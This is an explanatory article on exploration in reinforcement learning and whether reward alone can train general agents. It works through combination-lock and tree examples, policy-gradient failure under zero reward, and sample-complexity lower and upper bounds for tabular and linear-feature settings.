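# Exploration hardness in reinforcement learning and whether reward alone can train general agents

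## What is reward-only training, and why must an agent explore?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a warehouse, a conversation with a user) and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Much of the appeal is that checking whether a robot has stacked the plates is often far easier than writing down how to stack them. Some researchers expect that an agent pursuing reward hard enough would develop general intelligence. But an agent can learn only from rewards it has found, and in some environments finding the first one would take impractically long. Researchers study this difficulty as the problem of exploration.

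### A lock that opens after H correct presses

A lock has two buttons, red and blue. It opens after H correct presses in a row, and a single wrong press jams it until the next attempt. The only reward is 1, for opening the lock. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use a "combination lock" of this kind in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* to show why exploration matters. The example also illustrates the basic terms of the field.

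The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is either the number of correct presses so far or "jammed". An *action* is a press of one button. One attempt at the lock is an *episode*, and the *horizon* H is the number of decisions an episode allows. The lock has H + 2 states, including open and jammed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, which for the lock is either 0 or 1. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for each action, such as pressing at random or always pressing red.

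The lock is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each state and action, and a rule for where episodes start. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions, so the lock has S = H + 2 and A = 2. In real tasks, the agent often sees only part of the state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats that case as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must decide from observations that depend on a hidden state.

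Two further quantities describe how good a situation is. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows that policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If H = 3 and the agent presses buttons at random, the value is 1/8 in the starting state, 1/4 after one correct press, and 1/2 after two. In that last state, the correct button has a Q-value of 1 and the wrong one has a Q-value of 0. Under the best policy, every unjammed state has value 1. An agent that knew the best policy's Q-function could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

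An agent given the full description of the MDP can compute those numbers by dynamic programming, without touching the lock. It starts at the last position, where the correct button is worth 1, then moves back to the previous position, where the correct button leads to a state worth 1, and so on to the start. Reinforcement learning is for cases where the agent lacks this description and has to learn by acting.

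### Feedback on the chosen action only

In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, the training data include the right answers. For the lock, the data would be a list pairing each position with its correct button, and the learner would need to read it only once. More generally, Foster and Rakhlin show that a learner choosing among N candidate predictors, one of which is correct, can achieve an expected squared error proportional to log N divided by the number of examples. The lock has 2^H possible codes, but the logarithm of 2^H is proportional to H, so the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given error grows only linearly with H.

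A reward provides much less information. The agent sees what happens when it presses one button, but never what the other button would have done. Foster and Rakhlin compare this to a doctor who sees the effect of the treatment they prescribe but learns nothing about the alternatives. The agent's choices therefore determine what data it gets, which is why it must explore. Suppose the agent can choose between the lock and a lever that gives a reward of 0.1 per episode. After one pull of the lever and a few failed attempts at the lock, it estimates the lever's reward at 0.1 and the lock's at 0. An agent that always takes the option with the best estimate will now pull the lever forever, and no future observation will correct it, because the lever does give 0.1. It can avoid this only by sometimes acting against its current estimates.

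The simplest way to do that is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then, a rule called ε-greedy (ε is the chance of a random action). This is undirected exploration, because the agent does not aim for what it has not yet tried. In directed exploration, the agent tracks which states and actions it knows little about and steers towards them. When each episode holds a single decision, the difference is moderate: over T rounds, ε-greedy loses reward on the order of T^(2/3), against √T for the better methods. Foster and Rakhlin call the performance of ε-greedy "disastrous" on the lock, where random pressing succeeds with probability 1 in 2^H.

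### The policy gradient update

Many current systems, language models among them, learn by adjusting the policy directly. Write θ for the policy's adjustable parameters, typically the weights of a neural network, and π_θ(a | s) for the probability it gives to action a in state s. The agent plays out an episode and then changes its parameters as follows:

θ ← θ + α · Σ_t G_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

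Here G_t is the reward collected from step t to the end of the episode, and α is a small step size. The gradient term, ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The update therefore makes each action the agent took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. This basic version is called REINFORCE.

Suppose the agent has one parameter for each position in the lock, and a logistic function converts that parameter into the probability p of pressing the correct button. The gradient term for a correct press is 1 − p. If an agent with p = 1/2 at every position opens the lock, each of its H parameters rises by α/2. If it fails, G_t is zero at every step, so every term in the sum is zero and the parameters don't change. The agent is therefore just as likely as before to make the press that jammed the lock.

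(The true slope is not zero. Averaged over all possible episodes, the update does point towards the code. But almost all of that average comes from the rare successful episodes, and an agent that has not had one yet has an estimate of exactly zero.)

Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, observed the effect in a simulated auction where bids under a threshold win nothing. With ordinary random initialisation, most runs stayed at zero reward from the start. When the initial bids were set well above the threshold, they could still fall below it during training. At one step size, all three runs improved briefly and then dropped to near zero reward. Smaller, controlled updates prevented this collapse for REINFORCE in that setting, so an agent that starts outside a zero-reward region doesn't necessarily get stuck in it.

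A common refinement subtracts a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the expected return, from G_t. With a positive baseline, a failed episode changes the parameters to make the agent less likely to repeat what it just did. This helps when some attempts succeed, but Kumar and colleagues point out that when none do, the changes can fluctuate or cancel without moving the agent systematically towards the reward. Training methods for language models often use the average score of a group of answers to the same question as the baseline. If every answer fails, the difference between each score and the average is again zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, describes a run in which the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) deliberately created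 the same problem by asking a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten. Plain reinforcement learning never earned a reward, and three more elaborate methods that they had expected to cope with missing rewards did no better.

A failed episode can still provide information. The agent at the lock can see whether a press moved it forward or jammed the mechanism, so an attempt that earns no reward still reveals which button is wrong at that position and, with only two buttons, which one is correct. Foster and Rakhlin single out this extra feedback, the intermediate states, as what separates reinforcement learning from guessing whole policies and scoring them. REINFORCE in its simplest form discards this feedback, but a method that records it can do far better than pressing buttons blindly. The amount of feedback depends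 on the environment. If the lock hid its position and showed only "open" or "not open", the agent would be back to guessing whole codes. A language model writing an answer faces much the same problem, since the state it observes is the text it has just written, which gives it no new information about whether the answer is correct.

### What counts as reward-only

*Reward-only training* is training in which the agent's only guidance on what to do is a reward that defines the task. It excludes human demonstrations, pretraining on human data, and hints added to the reward. It restricts only guidance about behaviour, so the agent need not be a blank slate and can still receive several kinds of help that people tend to group with guidance.

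*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go and reached superhuman play in all three. It started from random play and trained on the results of its own games, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The paper describes this method as *tabula rasa*. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) disputes the phrase, arguing that the designers supplied the rules and game-specific representations in advance. The objection is partly fair, because AlphaZero simulates play to look ahead before each move, which an agent in an unknown environment cannot do until it has learned a model of that environment. But the rules only determine which moves are legal and who has won, not which moves are good. AlphaZero's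 training was therefore reward-only, though knowing the rules gave it a large advantage over an agent that must learn how its environment works.

Self-play gave it a second advantage. An agent that plays a copy of itself always faces an opponent of equal strength, and one side wins every game that isn't drawn, so even a beginner sees wins early. The lock provides no such early successes because its difficulty stays the same throughout training. Self-play fits the definition of reward-only training, but its success is weak evidence about tasks where every early attempt fails.

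Ordinarily, every episode begins at the start of the task. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from stronger forms of access, including a local simulator, which the agent can reset to any state it has already visited. At the lock, such an agent could return to the furthest position it had reached and try the other button without repeating the earlier presses. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such resets provably help when the agent generalises across states with certain linear models. The agent must still find good behaviour for itself. It has less to find if the designer picks starting states that already cover the important parts of the environment. If somebody chose those states by watching a person solve the task, they amount to a demonstration, and the training is no longer reward-only.

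Rewards with milestones usually fall outside the definition. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, contrasts a reward of 1 given only on reaching the goal with a dense reward that measures how similar the current state is to the goal. A lock that gave a reward of 1/H for each correct press would be trivial to open, since every press would be scored separately, but somebody who knew the code would have had to write that reward. A reward can still qualify if it is frequent. In the auctions of Kumar and colleagues, the agent pays for its bids at every step, and those payments belong to the task because the bidder cares about the money spent. An intermediate reward qualifies if it is part of what the designer wants, but not if it only guides the agent towards that. Some cases are borderline, such as points in a video game, which can be either.

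### How to read a lower bound

Much of the theory of exploration consists of lower bounds on *sample complexity*, the number of episodes or steps an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy. Each bound applies to a class of environments the agent might face, such as the locks with all 2^H possible codes. An algorithm's worst case is the environment in the class where it needs the most episodes or steps. A lower bound proves that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number in its worst case. Proving an upper bound takes only one algorithm that does well across the whole class.

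Every algorithm takes a long time to open some lock, but which lock that is depends on the algorithm. An agent that begins by pressing red H times opens the all-red lock on its first attempt, and for any other code, one could write an agent that tries that code first.

A simpler problem shows how the proofs work. An agent has T pulls on a machine with A levers, each of which gives a noisy reward. Its *regret* is the reward it loses compared with always pulling the best lever. Foster and Rakhlin prove that every algorithm has regret of at least the order of √(AT) on some machine, provided T is not small compared with A. They choose the machine based on the algorithm, starting with one where lever 1 gives Δ more reward on average than the others. If the algorithm uses at least half its pulls on the other levers, it loses at least TΔ/2. If not, some other lever gets at most a 1/(2(A − 1)) share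 of the pulls. They then construct a second machine, identical except that this lever now gives 2Δ more than the original baseline, making it the best. If Δ is a small multiple of √(A/T), the algorithm pulls that lever too few times to reliably tell the two machines apart. It therefore behaves much as before and loses at least TΔ/4 on the second machine.

So a lower bound does not establish how hard a typical member of the class is. It also applies only to the kind of access it assumes, and a bound for ordinary episodes may not hold once the agent can reset a simulator. Most of all, it depends on the class, which in Foster and Rakhlin's account represents what the learner knows beforehand. If the agent knows that the colours of the code alternate, the class shrinks from 2^H locks to two, and the agent can find the code in at most two attempts, although the lock is the same. Whether an exponential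 bound applies to a real task therefore depends on how much the agent can know, or safely assume, before its first attempt.

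## How many attempts can it take to find a reward?

In an environment without randomness, an agent that chooses among A actions at each of H steps can play A^H sequences in an episode. If only one of them earns a reward, the agent may have to try about half of them to find it, whatever algorithm it runs. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove this by counting.

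### A tree with one rewarded path

The proof uses an environment shaped like a tree. The agent starts at the root, each action leads down a different branch, and branches never rejoin, so the state is the list of actions taken so far. One of the A^H paths ends in a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. This gives A^H versions of the environment, which differ only in where the reward is. The agent may know the whole layout of the tree beforehand, as long as it does not know which path ends in the reward.

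Suppose the agent has tried m paths and found nothing. Its experience is then the same in every version whose reward lies on an untried path. If it stopped now, it would choose the same path in all those versions and be right in at most one. It would have found the reward in the m versions where the reward lies on a path it tried, so after m episodes it can be right in at most m + 1 versions. To be right in at least half of the A^H versions, it needs at least A^H/2 − 1 episodes.

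Choosing at random does not avoid this limit. If a randomised agent succeeded at least half the time in every version, it would succeed at least half the time on average across the versions. For some particular outcome of its coin flips, it would then succeed in at least half of the versions. But an agent with its coin flips fixed is deterministic, so the count above rules this out.

The bound is also nearly the best possible. Laidlaw and colleagues count an environment as solved once the agent has an even chance of returning an optimal policy. An agent can reach that point in any deterministic environment by listing all the action sequences in random order, playing half of them and keeping the best. This strategy gives an upper bound just one episode above the lower bound.

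Bad environments are also common here. Whatever algorithm it uses, an agent that gets a million episodes fails in almost every version of the tree, succeeding in only a million and one.

With three actions and 50 steps, there are 3^50 paths, or about 7.2 × 10^23. Half that many episodes, 3.6 × 10^23, would take about 11 million years at a billion episodes per second. Fifty decisions is not an unusually long task, since a program that acts 15 times a second in a video game makes that many in less than four seconds. Faster planning or a larger neural network would not help, because the bound is on the number of episodes.

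### The same number of codes on a lock

The lock in the previous section also has A^H possible codes. With three buttons and 50 positions, random pressing opens it with probability 3^−50 per attempt and takes 7.2 × 10^23 attempts on average, as in the tree. But the lock has only 52 states, and the agent sees at once which press jammed it. If the first press jams the lock, the agent can rule out every code that starts with that button, a third of the total, whereas a failed episode in the tree rules out only one path.

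To use this information, the agent only has to remember which buttons it has tried at each position. On each attempt, it repeats the presses it knows are correct, then tries a new button at the first position where it does not know the answer. After two failures at a position, only the third button is left, so at most 100 attempts can fail and the lock opens by the 101st. For general A and H, the maximum is (A − 1)H + 1 attempts. If the code is random, the agent averages one mistake per position and 51 attempts in total.

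| Three actions, 50 steps | Tree | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 1.1 × 10^24 | 52 |
| Random play, average episodes | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Best exploration, average episodes | 3.6 × 10^23 | 51 |
| Best exploration, most episodes | 7.2 × 10^23 | 101 |

Random play fails in both the tree and the lock, but a better algorithm can solve only the lock. Failed episodes on the lock contain plenty of information about where the reward is, which an agent that presses at random ignores. Failed episodes in the tree contain almost no such information, so even the best search is only twice as fast as random play.

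### Starting from zero, or starting high

Early work on exploration did not separate these two cases clearly. Whitehead (1991) analysed Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of the Q-function for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent updates its estimate as follows (leaving out discounting):

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + max_b Q(s′, b)]

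If all the estimates start at zero and the reward is zero, the right-hand side is zero too. The estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it has no basis for preferring any action and acts at random.

Whitehead calculated how long this wandering takes when the agent can undo its mistakes, unlike on the lock. The time depends on how often a random action leads away from the goal, ignoring actions that leave the distance unchanged. At exactly half, the expected time grows in proportion to the depth of the state space, meaning the greatest distance from the goal. At 55%, each extra step of depth multiplies the expected time by about 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so 100 extra steps multiply it by roughly 500 million. This can happen even in a two-dimensional grid, where the number of states grows only with the square of the depth. Whitehead thought it likely that many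 interesting tasks are above one half, because a robot that fits engine parts together at random will more often make things worse than better.

He concluded that agents need help from others. If a critic comments on individual actions, or the agent can watch other agents, the search time in his model grows at most linearly with the number of states. He thought learning a model of the environment was less promising, because the model doesn't help during the crucial first attempt.

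Two years later, Koenig and Simmons showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the agent doesn't need a teacher. When the agent has to reach a goal in a deterministic environment, a small change to the rewards or the starting estimates makes the search time polynomial. For example, the designer can give the agent a reward of −1 for every action. The estimate for an action then drops below zero once the agent has tried it, so the agent prefers untried actions, whose estimates are still zero. Starting all the estimates at a high value has a similar effect. Neither change contains information about where the goal is, so the training is still reward-only.

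*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a task like a combination lock, where Q-learning with initial values of zero learns nothing until it happens to make every correct choice in a row. The paper's own version of Q-learning adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and needs only polynomially many episodes to learn the task.

Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, named the two approaches undirected and directed exploration. According to the lecture notes *Efficient Exploration*, undirected methods consider only the current state, while directed methods consider more than that. Thrun and Moller objected that random exploration wastes time in regions the agent already knows well, and compared it to a child who keeps burning itself.

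### Planning a route to the unknown

Deterministic environments are forgiving, because one try reveals everything about an action. If outcomes are random, the agent has to try each action repeatedly, and it may need to make a long trip for every try. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gave the first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee for general MDPs. They called it E3, for "Explicit Explore or Exploit", and it works as follows:

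1. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes whichever action it has tried least often there.
2. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough to estimate the outcomes accurately, it marks the state as known.
3. It builds a model of the known states, with one extra state standing for everything else.
4. On reaching a known state, it computes two plans from the model. One collects as much reward as possible without leaving the known states, and the other has the best chance of reaching the extra state. The agent follows the reward plan if it is good enough and otherwise follows the exploration plan.

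At least one of the two plans is always worth following. If the known states alone cannot provide a return within α of what the best policy earns in the real environment, then the episodes in which that policy leaves the known states must contribute at least α to its average return. No episode can earn more than a maximum return G, so the policy must leave the known states with probability at least α/G. The exploration plan is at least as likely to reach an unknown state. A state becomes known after a limited number of visits, so exploration cannot go on forever.

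(For simplicity, Kearns and Singh first assume that the agent knows the best achievable return, so that it can tell when a plan is good enough. They later remove the assumption.)

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, replaced the two plans with one. Their agent also keeps a model, but in this model any action the agent has not tried often enough leads to a fictitious state with the highest possible reward at every step. The agent follows the best plan according to this model. If the plan passes through an unfamiliar action, the agent is likely to learn something. Otherwise, the plan is close to optimal, because the model never undervalues an alternative by much. Researchers call this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. It was already a popular trick, and Brafman and Tennenholtz justified it. In a later variant, from *The many faces of optimism* (2008), the designer controls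 how much the agent explores by making the initial model more or less optimistic.

On the three-button lock, R-max starts with a model in which every button leads to the maximum reward. Say the agent presses red and jams the lock. It spends the next few presses trying the buttons in the jammed state and finds that they do nothing. In the second episode, the model shows no reward after red at the first position, but green still leads to the maximum. The agent presses green, which is correct, and then tries red at the second position, which jams the lock again. In the third episode it tries blue at the first position, because in the model an untried button gives the maximum reward immediately, and this also jams the lock. In the fourth episode it presses green first because green leads to two buttons it has not yet tried, even though green has never earned a reward.

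An ε-greedy agent cannot plan several steps ahead to gain information. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls such planning deep exploration and illustrates it with a diver who must choose the right direction N times in a row to reach a chest. For N = 50, an agent choosing at random needs 2^50 (about 10^15) episodes on average to reach the chest, while one using deep exploration needs at most 50.

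The same reasoning gives a limit for any deterministic environment. One try is enough to learn what an action does in a given state, so every episode either tests a new combination of state and action or is optimal. At most S × A episodes can therefore be suboptimal. Laidlaw and colleagues state this limit as SAH steps. For the lock, the limit is 156 episodes, slightly more than the 101 needed by an agent that knows it is facing a lock. For the tree, S is itself about 10^24, so the limit holds but is too high to be useful.

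### Bonuses that shrink with each visit

A polynomial bound can still be very large. The number of tries that Kearns and Singh require before a state counts as known grows with (S × T × G/ε)^4, where S is the number of states, T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, G is the maximum return and ε is the allowed error. For 52 states, 50 steps, a maximum return of 1 and an error of 0.1, that factor alone is about 5 × 10^17. R-max replaces the fourth power with a cube, but its model doesn't use what the agent has learned about an action until the agent has tried that action often enough. Model-based interval estimation, which Strehl and Littman (2005) analysed, incorporates new experience more quickly and smoothly.

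UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms do this by adding a bonus to the reward when the agent plans. The agent averages the outcomes it has seen for each state and action, and the bonus is about cH/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that action in that state and c is a constant. The average of n noisy outcomes is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus is just large enough to keep the estimates optimistic. If the agent does worse than its estimates, it must have visited state-action pairs with large bonuses, and each visit shrinks those bonuses.

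A rough calculation shows how quickly this works. If the environment can behave differently at each step of an episode, the agent must learn about HSA combinations of step, state and action. Over n visits to a combination, the bonuses add up to at most 2cH√n. The agent takes KH steps over K episodes, and the total bonus is largest when those steps are divided evenly among the combinations, which gives 2cH²√(SAK). Up to constants and logarithms, this limits the total reward lost during learning, so the average loss per episode falls below ε after on the order of H⁴SA/ε² episodes. Foster and Rakhlin also prove that the reward an optimistic agent loses is polynomial in S, A and H.

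### How much better could any algorithm do?

Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, focused on how much data an agent needs. He measured this by counting the steps at which the agent acts noticeably worse than optimally, however late in training they occur. According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a timeline of such results, his work also removed an assumption in earlier guarantees about how quickly a policy's average reward settles down. This definition let researchers ask what is the smallest amount of data that would suffice in every finite environment of a given size.

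Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove that any algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs in its worst case an average of at least

(1/3456) · (H³SA/ε²) · log(1/δ) episodes,

provided ε is small compared with H and the horizon is long enough.

In the environment behind this bound, the agent starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it. It then walks down a tree to one of the leaves and takes a final action, which sends it to a good state or a bad one, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only after a fixed point in the episode, so leaving early brings no extra reward. Every combination of departure time, leaf and action leads to the good state with probability one half, except for one combination with a slightly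 higher probability, which the agent has to find.

The bound is the number of combinations multiplied by the number of episodes needed to test each one. There are about H/3 departure times, at least S/4 leaves and A actions, so the number of combinations is on the order of H × S × A. The good state gives reward for a number of steps proportional to H, so raising the probability of reaching it by about ε/H changes the return by ε. Telling a fair coin from one with that much bias takes on the order of H²/ε² flips. Each episode provides one flip for one combination, so the total is on the order of H³SA/ε².

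With 43 states, three actions, 50 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 1/16, the formula gives about 13,000 episodes, far more than the 101 for the lock. The number is higher because of noise, even though rewards are common in this environment, where about half of all episodes reach the good state. If the environment behaves the same way at every step, the departure time no longer matters and H³ in the formula becomes H².

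BPI-UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors. It uses tighter bonuses to remove the extra factor of H in the rough calculation above. The worst-case question is therefore largely settled for finite environments, and researchers are now looking for guarantees that improve when the environment is easier than the worst case. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives such a guarantee for a method in which the agent draws a random environment consistent with its data, plays optimally in it, and occasionally uses an episode for forced exploration.

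Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also give a version of their result that replaces S with the smaller of S and A^(H/3 − 2). The number of states therefore limits the difficulty in a small environment, but with enough states the limit is A^(H/3 − 2), which is still exponential in H, as in the tree.

### When every state is new

Most tasks people want a general agent to do have far too many states for a polynomial in S to be useful. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take about 10^17,000 different values. Almost none of these would ever occur, but slight camera noise is enough to make every image different from the ones before. An agent that treats each image as a separate state will therefore never have tried any action in its current state. Every action gets the same bonus, and directed exploration becomes no better than random.

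Text generation resembles the tree even more closely. A language model writes an answer by adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its state is the text so far, so two different sequences of tokens never lead to the same state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 sequences of length 20. If exactly one of them earned a reward, the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues would apply unchanged.

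Kearns and Singh acknowledged that they had not dealt with state spaces so large that the agent needs function approximation, meaning a model such as a neural network that estimates values for states the agent has not visited. Belomestny and colleagues call such approximation essential in large or continuous spaces. An agent with a camera could satisfy every theorem about finite environments and still never find the reward if it cannot apply what it learned in one state to others.

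## Does generalising across states remove the problem?

An agent that treats every camera image as a new state needs some way to carry over what it has learned. The usual way is to describe each state and action by a list of d numbers, called *features*, and to estimate values from those. For a warehouse robot, the features might include the distance to the shelf, the battery charge and the weight of the load. In the simplest version, the estimate is a weighted sum:

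Q(s, a) = θ_1 · φ_1(s, a) + … + θ_d · φ_d(s, a)

The designer supplies the features φ, and the agent has to learn the weights θ. The best policy's Q-function, Q*, is *realisable* if some choice of weights reproduces it exactly for every state and action. A table of values is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Researchers hope that the data the agent needs will then depend on the number of features, d, and not on the number of states. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, trace this hope to the 1960s, when early experiments suggested that a few features could approximate the optimal values of very large problems.

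An agent given the true Q* for d sufficiently different state-action pairs could find the weights by solving d equations. But Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent would collect by taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, which it does not yet know how to do. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent can still limit itself to at most d suboptimal episodes if the environment is fully deterministic and Q* is exactly realisable. Roughly, each episode either goes as well as the agent's most optimistic remaining hypothesis predicted or rules out at least one dimension of possible weights. Small departures from these assumptions can make the number of episodes needed exponential again.

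### Features that almost fit

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) assumed that a weighted sum of the features matches the Q-function of every policy, not just the best one, to within a small error δ. They proved that if δ is at least on the order of √(H/d), an agent can still need a number of episodes exponential in H to find a policy within 1/2 of the best. This holds even when the agent has only two actions, the environment is deterministic, and the agent knows everything in advance except the reward.

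The proof uses the tree from the previous section, with two actions and one rewarded path. In a slight variant with H = 50, each branch has its own features, a random list of d numbers scaled to length 1. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, 8 · log(k)/γ² dimensions can hold k vectors whose pairwise dot products all lie between −γ and γ. No level of the tree has more than 2^50 branches, so about 28,000 features are enough for γ = 0.1.

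Suppose the weights at each level are the features of the branch on the rewarded path. Their dot product with that branch's features is 1, which is its true Q-value. Every other branch has a true Q-value of 0 and gets a dot product between −0.1 and 0.1, so the fit is within 0.1 everywhere. For other policies, if the policy would complete the rewarded path from that branch with probability p, multiplying the weights by p gives a fit that is at least as close.

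But the features are the same wherever the reward is, so the counting argument from the previous section applies unchanged. The agent needs at least 2^49 − 1 episodes, or about 560 trillion, for a 50% chance of success. It learns almost nothing about the other branches from a failure on one, because the features predict a value near zero there for nearly every possible location of the reward.

Supervised learning would have no trouble with the same features. If a learner were given a million randomly chosen branches from the last level, each labelled with its true Q-value, the labels would almost certainly all be 0. The learner would then predict 0 everywhere and be right about practically every further branch drawn in the same way. These predictions would not help an agent find the reward, because the one branch that matters is missing from the data. A single episode from somebody who already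 knew the path would reveal it. Du and colleagues argue that the difficulty arises because learning is efficient on any fixed distribution of data, but the agent does not know on which distribution its predictions need to be accurate.

Weisz and colleagues report that with a simulator, polynomially many samples are enough to get within about √d · δ of the best return, where d is the number of features and δ is the error. For 28,000 features and an error of 0.1, that gap is about 17, so the bound guarantees nothing when the highest possible return is 1. Ignoring constants, the error would have to be below 0.006 for the guarantee to be useful.

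Du and colleagues argue that their example is not pathological, since almost any random choice of features produces it. That is true of this tree, but random features are the least helpful kind because they carry no information about which branches resemble each other. People train neural networks in the hope of getting features that do. The theorem shows that a close fit is not enough by itself, but it doesn't establish how often learned features fail in this way.

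Representing the best policy is an even weaker guarantee than representing its values. In the tree, a single feature that is +1 for the left action and −1 for the right can represent the best policy, with one weight per level whose sign gives the correct turn. The agent has only 50 signs to learn, but it still has to search 2^50 combinations. Du and colleagues prove a similar bound when the features separate the best action from the others by a clear margin. An agent that could watch an expert would need only polynomially many examples.

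### An exact fit and a simulator

The 2019 paper left open whether an exact fit of Q* would be enough in environments with some randomness. Weisz and colleagues proved that it is not. Even with a simulator that returns a reward and next state for any state-action pair the agent queries, the agent can need a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. Their environments are deterministic except for random rewards at the last step, and the number of actions is exponential in d.

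In the construction, the same action is best in every state of a tree. Taking it gives a reward immediately and ends the game, while any other action leads one level down. The values shrink geometrically with depth, so at the bottom the differences between actions are exponentially small and the randomness in the rewards hides them. The agent can either guess the best action among exponentially many or average an enormous number of rewards at the bottom. The features relate values at the top of the tree to values at the bottom, as realisability requires, but the agent can't measure the bottom values precisely enough to use that relationship.

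Few real tasks have that many separate actions. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, reduced the requirement to the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, which is ten actions when d = 10,000 and H = 100. The resulting bound is much weaker, because it is exponential only in that same quantity. They also found that with a fixed number of actions and deterministic transitions, polynomially many queries are enough even if the rewards are random. They left open the case of few actions and random transitions.

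### A clear best action

The hard examples of 2020 depend on tiny differences between actions, so a natural remedy is to assume that in every state the best action is better than the second-best by at least some constant. With a simulator, this assumption solves the problem. The agent starts at the last step, estimates values there closely enough to identify the best action, and then works backwards one step at a time. Because it already acts optimally in all later steps, the total reward it collects is an unbiased estimate of Q*, and errors do not build up from step to step.

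Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that this remedy fails for an agent that must play ordinary episodes. In their example, one of exponentially many actions is again the best everywhere, by a margin of at least 1/24. Every other action ends the episode with probability at least one half. The agent learns which action is best only by happening to take it or by surviving to the last step. In a 50-step episode, the chance of surviving that long without taking the best action is at most 1 in 2^49.

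This example would be easy for an agent that could save its position and reload it. Even a wrong action lets the episode continue with probability at least 1/6, so by retrying each step the agent would reach the end in at most about 300 tries on average. Rewards at the last step are exact linear measurements of the weights, and roughly d of them are enough to find the best action. A simulator that allows this kind of reloading can make an exponential difference when the agent has to generalise, although Wang and colleagues point out that it hardly changes the known sample bounds in small finite environments.

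| What the features and environment guarantee | With a simulator | In ordinary episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Q* fits exactly, everything deterministic | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Every Q-function fits up to a small error, two actions | Exponential | Exponential |
| Q* fits exactly, exponentially many actions | Exponential | Exponential |
| The same, with a constant gap below the best action | Polynomial | Exponential |

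### Conditions that keep the data polynomial

In all these examples, the features can represent the correct Q-values but not the intermediate targets used to learn them. A typical algorithm fits Q-values at the last step, then uses the fitted values to compute targets for the step before, and so on. The target for a state-action pair is its reward plus the best estimated value of the next state. Realisability guarantees only that the features can represent this target if the later estimates are already correct. *Bellman completeness* is the stronger requirement that they can represent the target for every estimate the agent might hold.

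One kind of environment that meets it is the *linear MDP*, where rewards are weighted sums of the features and so is the probability of each next state:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ_1(s, a) · ψ_1(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) · ψ_d(s′)

The average of any function over next states is then also a weighted sum of the features, so every target is representable. But according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a richer class of functions can violate completeness more than a smaller one, because each added function creates a new target to represent. A bigger neural network may therefore make the violation worse.

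*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, in which the agent starts with N candidate Q-functions and follows the policy of the one that predicts the highest return. If the policy achieves that return, the agent stops. If not, the candidate's predictions at some step must disagree with the rewards and values that followed. The agent then collects more episodes with that policy and discards every candidate that is inconsistent with them. To bound the number of rounds, Jiang and colleagues tabulate the average inconsistency of each candidate under each candidate's policy. The *Bellman rank* M is the rank of this table, or the number of independent patterns in it. Apart from sampling error, each round at a given step reveals a new pattern, so there are at most M × H rounds. The agent needs on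 the order of M²H³A · log(N)/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of different observations.

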